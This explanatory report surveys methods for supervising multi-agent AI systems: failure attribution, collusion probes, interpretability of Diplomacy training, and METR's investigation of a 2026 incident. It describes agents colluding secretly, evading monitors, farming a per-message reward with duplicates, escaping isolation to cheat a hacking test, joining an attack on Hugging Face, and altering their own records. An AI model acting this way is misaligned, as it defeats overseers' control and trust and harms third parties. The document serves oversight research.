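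On the short CaptainAgent logs, all three methods found the exact step less often than guessing would. Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 26% and binary search's to 24%, but the all-at-once method stayed at 13%. Naming the agent is easier, partly because a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent spoke several times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

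Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole log to compare the agents, but has trouble picking a single step out of so much text. Reading step by step makes the agents harder to compare, because the model has to judge each message before it sees what the other agents did with it. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

The methods were more useful when their results were combined across logs. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. That may be enough to choose which agent to improve, but not to investigate a particular failure.

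### Layered summaries and a panel of analysts

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, by Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac at Amazon, describes ECHO, a method meant to make long logs more manageable by keeping less detail the further a message is from the step under examination. ECHO keeps that step and its neighbours in full, reduces steps two or three away to key decisions and steps four to six away to short summaries, and keeps only milestones from the rest. It shortens the messages using a simple text search for phrases such as "Therefore" or "I conclude".

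Three copies of a language model then analyse the log separately. ECHO draws their instructions at random from six roles, including one that requires clear proof before blaming any agent and one that looks for subtle errors. Each copy names a culprit and states its confidence. ECHO discards votes with confidence below 0.3 and weights the rest by confidence. It treats which agent was at fault and which step went wrong as separate questions.

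With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ECHO identified the right agent in 67–69% of cases and the exact step in 27–29%. Its advantage over simple methods was largest on the long Magentic-One logs, where it found 28% of the steps and the best simple method found 7%. On the short logs, when the models had the correct answer, ECHO found 29% of the steps and the step-by-step method found 27%.

The layered summaries explain little of this. By themselves they raised exact-step accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Adding the panel raised it to about 45% on the short logs and 22–23% on the long ones. The final version of ECHO also separates the two questions, which helped on the long logs but cut accuracy on the short ones to below 30%. Doubling the panel to six analysts didn't help.

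Some of ECHO's advantage over the simple methods may come from the model it runs on. Banerjee and colleagues list the same token counts for those methods as Zhang and colleagues reported, which suggests that at least some of the comparison figures come from the earlier GPT-4o runs. Still, ECHO found 16% of the faulty steps in the long logs when it ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model than GPT-4o, so the method itself probably helps.

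### Scores in late 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight methods on Who&When with three recent models. Its own method, also called DeFA, has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and where it spread, and picks the step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

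In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, and an assistant uses it to compare two rankings at step 16. The answer at step 19 is that the rankings share five films. The correct number is six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the assistant had left it out of the comparison, so DeFA attributes the error to step 16, as the human annotators did.

The table gives results for GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA did best, on all 184 logs.

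| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 63% | 18% | 47% | 69% |
| Step by step | 47% | 27% | 41% | 61% |
| Binary search | 55% | 32% | 45% | 61% |
| DeFA | 72% | 53% | 57% | 72% |

Better models account for some of the progress since 2025. Binary search found the exact step where the task went wrong in 32–38% of logs with the three new models, compared with roughly 14–19% with GPT-4o when the two sets of logs are combined.

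The all-at-once score rises from 18% to 47% when a neighbouring step also counts as correct. A model that reads the whole log may often find the right place but misnumber the step, or blame an adjacent message. With a margin of three steps, the all-at-once method came close to DeFA on GLM-5.2 and beat it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring 73% to DeFA's 69%. A supervisor who plans to read the surrounding messages anyway would therefore gain less from DeFA than the exact-step scores suggest.

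### Planted errors

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so some benchmarks create failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro starts from successful runs, introduces an error at one step, and keeps only the runs that then fail. This has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Methods score much higher on this benchmark than on human-labelled ones. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80% of the time with GLM-5.2, and the all-at-once method found it 70% of the time.

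However, planted errors can leave clues that reveal the faulty step without any diagnosis of the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others, so it could not check a claim against earlier evidence. It still picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and, using only the reasoning text, in 95% of the 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, given the full log, was right 59% of the time on the first system.

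That system had another clue, because the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. The steps generated after the error included no reasoning. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, fell by 4 and 9 points.

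A trained detector may also do badly on natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since all the coding failures were planted, but a supervisor should still test a trained detector on natural failures before relying on it. Before testing any method, *BLADE* (2026) removes the metadata that reveals where errors were planted, although this would not remove clues in the wording.

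### When several messages share the blame

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if the task would have succeeded had that step and every later step been correct. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Taken literally, this rule would always select the first mistake in the log, even a harmless one, because correcting it and everything after it would leave no mistakes. The three expert annotators therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective. The annotators were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The rule also favours early steps, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds that the labelled errors in the Who&When dataset tend to come early.

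Suppose that in the cancelled order, both failure reports copied a wrong temperature limit from the same data sheet. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, whichever report came first would be to blame, but under leave-one-out, neither would be. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule, which places the blame at the point where failure became inevitable. If a third agent was assigned to check the reports, that agent would be to blame under this rule, because the order could still have been saved until the agent missed the error. A supervisor should look at the first report to fix the source of the error, and at the checker to find out why the safeguard failed.

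Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators before the annotators discussed any cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

Annotators seem to agree less when they can blame as many steps as they like. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), In, Kim and colleagues hired three specialists to mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one specialist might expect them to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

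In and colleagues conclude that language models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted just one right answer. They ran each model three times and ranked steps by how often the model attributed the failure to them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the steps marked by the most people first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, so models and people do tend to pick the same steps. But the researchers changed the models and the scoring as well as the labels, so their results don't show how much the old labels lowered earlier scores. Exact-step accuracy on the old labels has since reached 53%, so those labels can't have been the only obstacle.

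Allowing more than one agent to be at fault also makes scoring harder. Aegis, a benchmark where the answer is the set of agents at fault, gives partial credit. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49% with partial credit, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 scored 21% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

Missing information adds to the uncertainty and puts a supervisor who has only the messages at a serious disadvantage. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they had read. Chen and colleagues judge that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the dataset's failures from the outputs alone. They collected 220 failure logs that include each agent's full input. A model that could search these logs found the right step 30% of the time, but only 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system.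 Letting it also rerun the agents from suspect steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 33%.

### Stepping in before the task fails

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a monitor that acts during the conversation. They reasoned that an agent unsure what to do is likely to mislead the others. When an agent names a suspect in a detective game, for example, the monitor measures how the model's probability was spread over the words it could have written there. One measure is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one word and grows as the probability is spread more evenly. A simple classifier, trained on finished games, uses such measures and the turn number to estimate the group's chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor resets the exchange.

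The researchers tested this on three tasks. Two are versions of a detective game. In the first, an agent knows what the culprit looks like and has to question another agent that knows the suspects. In the second, every agent knows the suspects but only some of the facts about the culprit. A reset restarts the game. In the third task, agents share a stock of fish that doubles each round up to its original size, so they have to avoid taking too much. They can't return fish they have caught, so a reset only repeats the last discussion.

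Across three models, success rates rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the first version of the detective game and by 4 to 7 in the second. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama-3.1-70B with 14 suspects and two resets allowed. In the fishing task, the stock survived in 55% of games with Qwen-1.5-110B, up from 35%, but the difference is only four games out of 20 and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

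The timing of a reset seems to matter, although a second attempt might help regardless of what triggered it. In the first detective game, Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded 60% of the time without resets and 70% with one. When the worst of the researchers' classifiers triggered the reset, it succeeded only 62% of the time, although the games took about as many turns. Resetting only the agent that had triggered the alarm lowered success to 57%, perhaps because the misleading messages were still in the conversation.

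Barbi and colleagues read 50 exchanges that had triggered an alarm. In 48% an agent had shared false information, in 16% one kept asking about the same suspect, and in 12% one forgot its role or something it had learned. The researchers found no problem in the remaining 24%. False alarms matter more in live use than in the benchmarks above, because those benchmarks start from runs that have already failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes of Who&When Pro.

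The monitor made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long, and it needs finished runs with known outcomes for training. It also relies on the agent being uncertain, so it could miss an agent that is confidently wrong or one that misleads the others on purpose. Restarting may also be harder outside a game, since an agent that has already paid for a table may not be able to undo the purchase.

### Recovering who wrote what

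All these methods depend on the supervisor knowing which agent wrote which message. That information can disappear when someone pastes the agents' output into an email or a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a statistical mark in each agent's writing, so that the supervisor can identify the author from the text alone.

Each agent has its own secret key. Before each word, the agent's model scores every possible next word. The marking software shuffles the list of words in an order set by the key and the preceding word, slightly raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern also set by the key, and then undoes the shuffle. The text still reads normally, but over a long passage the agent chooses words with raised scores more often than expected by chance. Someone with the keys can test each stretch of about 64 words or word fragments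 against every agent's pattern and look for places where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, this method assigned 94–96% of the text to the right agent. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference. Language models that had to work out the authors from the text alone got 19–32% right, but a simple classifier that used only word patterns reached 80–84%. A supervisor who has samples of each agent's writing may therefore be able to tell which agent wrote much of the text without marks.

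Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tested whether the marks restored enough information to find the agent at fault. In a separate test, they scrambled the boundaries between messages. The table shows how often each method identified the right agent.

| Method | Original log | Names removed | Names removed, marks used | Boundaries scrambled | Boundaries scrambled, marks used |
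|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 5% | 26% | 25% | 39% |
| Step by step | 35% | 0% | 24% | 36% | 27% |
| Binary search | 44% | 0% | 22% | 33% | 37% |

The marks helped a lot when the names were missing, though accuracy stayed well below its level on the original logs. When the boundaries were scrambled, the marks made the step-by-step method less accurate. They did little to help find the exact step, and with scrambled boundaries the all-at-once method's score on that task fell from 16% to 6%.

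The authorship tests also joined the agents' messages largely unedited. If a final agent instead rewrites the messages into a single report, the text will mostly carry that agent's mark, and the supervisor will not learn which agent supplied a false claim.

Marking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the models, because the software has to adjust the scores as the model writes. A business that rents a model and receives only its text cannot add marks, and nobody can add them to text that already exists. In a dispute over the table, the buyer could check messages from the seller's agent only if the seller had marked them and shared the key. But the same key creates and detects the mark, so the buyer could then produce text that appears to come from the seller's agent.

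## Reading agents' internal activations alongside their messages

A supervisor who runs the models can read their activations as well as their messages. This helps most when the messages leave something out. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents secretly worked for the option the evidence did not support. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluding agent argued for that option in public before the vote. A program that knew every agent's public position in every round caught none of these attempts, while a classifier that read activations caught 77%, with both set to raise false alarms in 1% of honest groups. It is less clear what the classifier detected.

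### A probe and a sparse autoencoder

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose the supervisor of the seller's agent has recorded its activations during many past delivery offers, and has labelled each offer as sound or as one the agent had reason to doubt. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. Training might produce this formula:

score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

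If the doubtful offers have average activations of (2, 1), their average score is 2.0, and if the sound ones average (0.5, 0), theirs is 0.3. When the agent offers Thursday with activations of (1.5, 1), the score is 1.7, so this offer resembles the doubtful ones. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activations extend in that direction.

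Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of the property the supervisor wants to find. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of many thousands, and a person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. While the buyer's agent reads "Thursday works if the van is back from the garage", the active features might include ones for days of the week, vehicles and conditions. If the feature for conditions is inactive when the agent writes the calendar entry, the agent may have lost track of the condition.

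### Combining the scores of several agents

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended probes to groups. One agent's score may not be enough to detect collusion, because two colluders might each score only slightly above normal, or a sensitive topic might raise every agent's score. The supervisor also doesn't know in advance which agents are colluding. The researchers compared five ways of combining information from four agents:

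| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
| Deception Split | The average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier trained on the scores' variance, range, split and average |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier trained on all four agents' activations, ordered by score |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to each other, without any scores |

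If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.8. If the topic raised all four scores to about 2, Peak Suspicion would hardly change, but Deception Split would fall almost to zero. One weakness of Deception Split is that it assumes exactly two colluders.

The researchers trained the probes on committees that had to choose between two options. In one scenario, a hospital's largest benefactor wants a liver to go to the patient with the worse prognosis. Two of the four agents know this and agree in a private channel to argue for that patient on medical grounds. Out of 50 such scenarios, the researchers kept the 36 in which both colluders voted as planned and their messages showed coordination.

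They then tested the probes on other tasks without retraining them. Six involved professional work, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. In one code review, an agent submits code with a hidden security flaw and its partner comments only on trivial matters. In the last task, blackjack, one agent counts cards and signals the count to its partner through casual conversation. Each pair invented its own signals. In one game, an agent complained about the weather to tell its partner to sit out the next hand.

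Each result below is an AUROC score, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion ranks above a randomly chosen honest run. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Professional work, Qwen3-32B | Professional work, GPT-OSS-20B | Blackjack, Qwen3-32B | Blackjack, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
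| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For all four tested models, the best method for each task scored 1.00 on the committees, at least 0.99 on blackjack, and between 0.72 and 0.93 on professional work. But a supervisor would have to choose a method before knowing the answers, and the best choice can depend on the model. On professional work, Activation Alignment was the worst method with Qwen and the best with GPT-OSS.

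A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model on which the probes worked best, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in professional work at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, the best AUROC on professional work was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded, although collusion in blackjack remained easy to detect.

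Language models that read only the blackjack conversations did much worse than the probes unless they knew what to look for. Without hints, Qwen3-32B flagged 1 of the 20 games with collusion, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. After reading examples from the committees, Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. This is the fairest comparison with the probes. After reading examples of blackjack signalling, Sonnet made no mistakes. The probes' advantage is greatest when the supervisor can't anticipate how agents will collude.

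### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In all of these tests, the researchers had told the colluders to collude but had not told the honest agents to. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same secret instruction and refused to follow it. In committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, a probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46.

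Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its negative examples. It reached an AUROC of 1.00, but a refuser's prompt contained an extra sentence about having declined, which the probe could have used. When the researchers removed the secret instructions and private messages from the context and had the model reread the agents' public words, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, so it may have relied on the instruction less than the drop suggests.

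A comparison with unchanged prompts supports the same conclusion. Some agents were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The stronger probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the agents acted on the instruction.

The timing of a test can also inflate results. A monitor that scores a committee after the vote can look for votes for the wrong option. That rule reached an AUROC of 0.99 for successful collusion but found nothing before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman believe that Rose and colleagues' committee tests have this flaw. Rose and colleagues' paper is unclear about this, because one appendix describes activations from the discussion rounds and another describes activations from the final vote.

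Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical prompts and letting each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained to separate the agents that joined from those that refused still had an AUROC of 0.73 on the earlier test with the instructions removed. Activations therefore seem to carry some information about the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts, and more training examples did not help.

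Detecting the instruction is still useful when the supervisor can't see it, for example when an attacker has planted it in a web page that an agent reads. Training can also give an agent a goal that appears in no prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned copies of the model on colluders' replies and gave them only honest instructions. Their stronger probe distinguished these agents from copies fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set earlier, it also flagged 21% of the groups with honest copies. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with colluding copies.

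Results are weakest for collusion that nobody instructed. Rose and colleagues recreated a task in which two agents review each other's work, but a software bug stops them from sending enough text to check it. Some agents approve the work anyway. Three of the five methods performed at chance and the best reached 0.73. The agents mentioned the collusion in only 2 of 229 rounds, although Rose and colleagues caution that some may simply have judged the work badly rather than colluded. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe also performed at chance on episodes from the study that introduced the task. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 on those episodes because the agents discussed the collusion openly. A supervisor with access to activations should therefore keep reading the messages as well.

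### Changes in behaviour during Diplomacy training

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find, but a supervisor may want to know how agents' behaviour is changing without knowing which changes to expect. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning in two runs. The model improved in one run and stalled in the other.

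The researchers passed the agent's game records through another model, Gemma 3, and their sparse autoencoder split Gemma's activations, not those of the agent in training, into 262,000 features. The features are in effect tags for the text, so anyone with transcripts can use this method, even for a closed model. But it can't reveal anything that the agent left out of its transcript.

The researchers looked for features that became more or less common in the agent's writing as training went on. Many were uninformative on their own, so a language model grouped related ones. Separately, one language model summarised each game and then each batch of games. Another used the batch summaries to suggest what had changed.

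The features mostly picked up details of wording. As training progressed, the agent adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, asked more questions to gather intelligence, and corrected itself more often in its reasoning. The summaries picked up broader patterns, such as coordinated alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools.

Yan and colleagues checked these hypotheses in three ways. First, three developers of the training environment rated whether each one was worth exploring. Next, a language model read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later, with and without seeing the hypothesis. Finally, 32 volunteers did the same task for 18 of the hypotheses.

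| Source of the hypothesis | Developers' ratings that called it worth exploring | Hypotheses that passed the test with a language model | Hypotheses that improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

An explanation can sound useful and still mislead people who rely on it. The developers liked the summaries most, but they helped least in the guessing tasks. The hypothesis about imperial role-play raised volunteers' accuracy by 35 percentage points, while one about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language.

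The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summaries, though, because an excerpt of about 200 words is more likely to show a verbal habit than an alliance that develops over a whole game. Each hypothesis also received only about 15 volunteer responses. None of the examples that Yan and colleagues list for single features and summaries is statistically significant, so the counts for those two sources are hard to interpret.

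They also added ten of the behaviours to the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this increase as clearly significant (p = 0.006), but their test statistic matches 20 games per condition, and they describe only ten. With ten games per condition, and if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the p-value would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

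A feature linked to the tool that ends a game phase began to differ between the successful and failing runs at batch 6, three batches before their rewards diverged. Such an early signal could help a supervisor, but the researchers found it by comparing two finished runs, so it doesn't show that they would have recognised the warning at the time.

The features also exposed a side effect of the reward. The agent earned a small bonus for each message, and late in training it began to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends and could have tracked them from the start, but only if someone had thought to look for duplicates. A supervisor could have mistaken the growing number of messages for closer cooperation.

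### One set of features for each turn

Standard sparse autoencoders describe a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long conversation produces an unmanageable number of active features, many of which only detect particular words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, June 2026) proposes averaging a model's activations over a whole turn before splitting them into features. Details that vary from word to word mostly cancel out, while properties of the whole turn, such as its topic or tone, remain. The paper's autoencoder describes each turn with about 128 active features, however long the turn is.

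In one example, an assistant says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The standard features picked up digits and arithmetic but not the error.

When a language model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, turn-averaged features won 88% of comparisons on average. But when the judge had to match features to the right text out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the best version of the standard features. A supervisor reading turn-averaged features could therefore learn that the seller's agent was arranging a delivery but miss the condition about the van.

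Der and colleagues used the features to trace a model's behaviour through a 14-turn conversation. The model first refused a user's requests, later complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. To explain the nonsense, the researchers built an attribution graph, whose arrows estimate how much each feature affects later ones. After automatic pruning, the graph still had about 1,300 features and 110,000 arrows, so they followed the strongest arrows by hand.

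The path led back from a feature for repetitive text to one labelled "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules", and from there to features of earlier turns about nuclear weapons, domination and AI safety disclaimers. Text-only methods could have identified the earlier turns, but not what the model had represented when it processed them. A graph built from standard features led instead to chemical names and the JSON data format, neither of which explains the nonsense.

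The researchers assembled this single case by hand, and a plausible story is easier to find among 110,000 arrows than among a hundred. They tested the method more systematically by strengthening individual features in 300 other conversations and measuring the effect on later features. The effects were nearly always in the predicted direction. Predictions of their size were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for standard ones, and accuracy fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. They did not run this test on conversations as long as 14 turns.

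Another test used a 12-paragraph system prompt and questions that each depended on one of the paragraphs. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and standard features did about as well. So far, turn-averaging has mainly helped by making the graph small enough for a person to explore.

The conversations were between a user and one model. In principle, a turn could also be a message from another agent. The graph would then show how the receiving model processed the message, but not why the sender wrote it.

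### Who can read activations, and how far to trust the labels

Developers and people who run open-weight models can read activations, and Rose and colleagues point out that outside evaluators sometimes can too, before a model's release. A business that rents closed models depends on whatever checks the developer runs.

Access is even harder when agents belong to different companies. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent run on models from rival developers, each developer can read only its own model's activations. Sharing the activations would not be enough, because different models represent information differently. Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers at each layer and GPT-OSS-120B produces 2,880, so Rose and colleagues had to discard some to apply a probe from one model to the other. They call that experiment exploratory. The developers could instead each run their own probe and share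 only the scores, but they would still have to agree on a common scale and trust each other to report honestly.

An alarm threshold set on one task can give more false alarms on another, even within one company. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, it still ranked runs almost perfectly, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. The share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned the agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

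The labels on features and probes can also be wrong. Der and colleagues had a language model label each feature after reading the 25 examples that activated it most, so the label may not fit examples that activate the feature less strongly. Yan and colleagues cite research in which automatic measures of label quality could not distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. Rose and colleagues call their probe's learned direction the "deception direction", but Mohsin and Rahman's results suggest that such a probe mainly detects a secret instruction.

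Intervening on activations can help check whether a probe's label is right. Mohsin and Rahman erased their stronger probe's direction from the colluders' activations, and the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction did not lower it. But adding the probe's direction to agents that had refused did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents holding a collusive goal more than deciding to act on it. If so, an alarm from such a probe would justify a closer look at an agent but would not show that it had colluded.

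## How investigators read agents' messages after real incidents

Investigators of the main 2026 incidents involving groups of agents worked from text, not activations. Some had the agents' transcripts, while others had only messages the agents had left on a public website.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They mostly used the messages to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

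METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned from the agents' messages and transcripts. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

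The investigators could read the agents' records but could run few experiments on the agents themselves. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so nobody could rerun those agents with a message removed. They had to judge a message's influence from what the agents that read it did next.

### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The part of OpenAI's system that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. Around 1.2 million began with a prefix the agents used for their messages, and OpenAI gave the investigators all of these. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the remaining entries and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication.

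Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because agents split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators grouped the fragments and tried to decode them. They sorted the other entries by the words agents usually used to start their messages, such as "ASK", "RESULT" or "HOLD".

| Kind of entry | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Fragments of files | 1,048,169 (from 5,855 files) |
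| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as asking others to wait | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |
| Unclassified | 81,751 |

Files make up 87% of the entries but less than a tenth of the identified messages and files. The total also depends on what counts as a message. METR's figure of about 63,000 non-file messages matches the sum of the messages classed as information, questions and results. Adding coordination messages and automatic logs brings the total to about 70,000.

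The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer, so an agent could have passed on something important in a file that no person has read.

Another weakness of sorting by opening words is that it relies on labels the agents chose, so a message that opens with "RESULT" counts as a result whatever it contains. METR expects most of the 351 entries it classified as one kind of automatic alert to be false positives. It also suspects that its count of 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents is much too low, because agents addressed each other in many ways.

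### Tracing messages to their writers

An entry on the board shows the text and usually a name the sender chose. The investigators needed transcripts to find out why an agent wrote a message and what other agents did after reading it. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

They tested how complete this collection was by drawing 100 non-file messages at random from the board. A language-model agent then searched every transcript for the action that had written each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely writer for six, but could not trace the remaining one.

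Several of the seven actions were missing because the transcripts had gaps. Three messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended. Two came from an agent whose environment had reset to an earlier state, erasing part of its transcript. This agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

METR concludes that the transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The sample is consistent with both figures but too small to confirm them. The 95% confidence interval for the first, based on 99 messages out of 100, starts just below 95%. The interval for the second, based on 93 out of 100, runs from 86% to 97%.

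The same test had exposed a serious gap earlier. During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

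OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for references to the board. The investigators already had some of them. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but with the larger collection they could follow projects from one agent to the next. They also found that some agents had altered small parts of their own records.

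Sampling from the board cannot show how much communication happened elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same software. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. METR also found agents sharing files through outside services, though its searches suggest this was a small minority of the communication.

#### Who is speaking

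The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but concluded that it usually did once they could trace almost any message to its writer.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages with private keys, so that anyone with the matching public key could check who had signed them. METR found 19 agents that had posted public keys by the end of that day, and 429 signed messages.

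Unlike the key to Nian and colleagues' hidden marks, a public key lets a reader check a signature but not forge one. But a signature proves only that the message came from whoever first posted the key under that name. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

#### Following a message to its reader

With transcripts from both sides, the investigators could sometimes trace how one agent's message led to another's decision. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent replied with a veto, and the first agent then wrote in its reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email".

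This is much better evidence of influence than the messages alone, because the agent names the message it read and acts on it. It still does not show what the agent would have done without the veto, since the agent already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway.

Transcripts also helped investigators distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox on the board for messages from other agents, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board too crowded and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent looked at a mailbox seven minutes after it was created and reasoned that it would use "this new convention". Someone reading only the board would have thought that all three agents were part of the same spreading habit.

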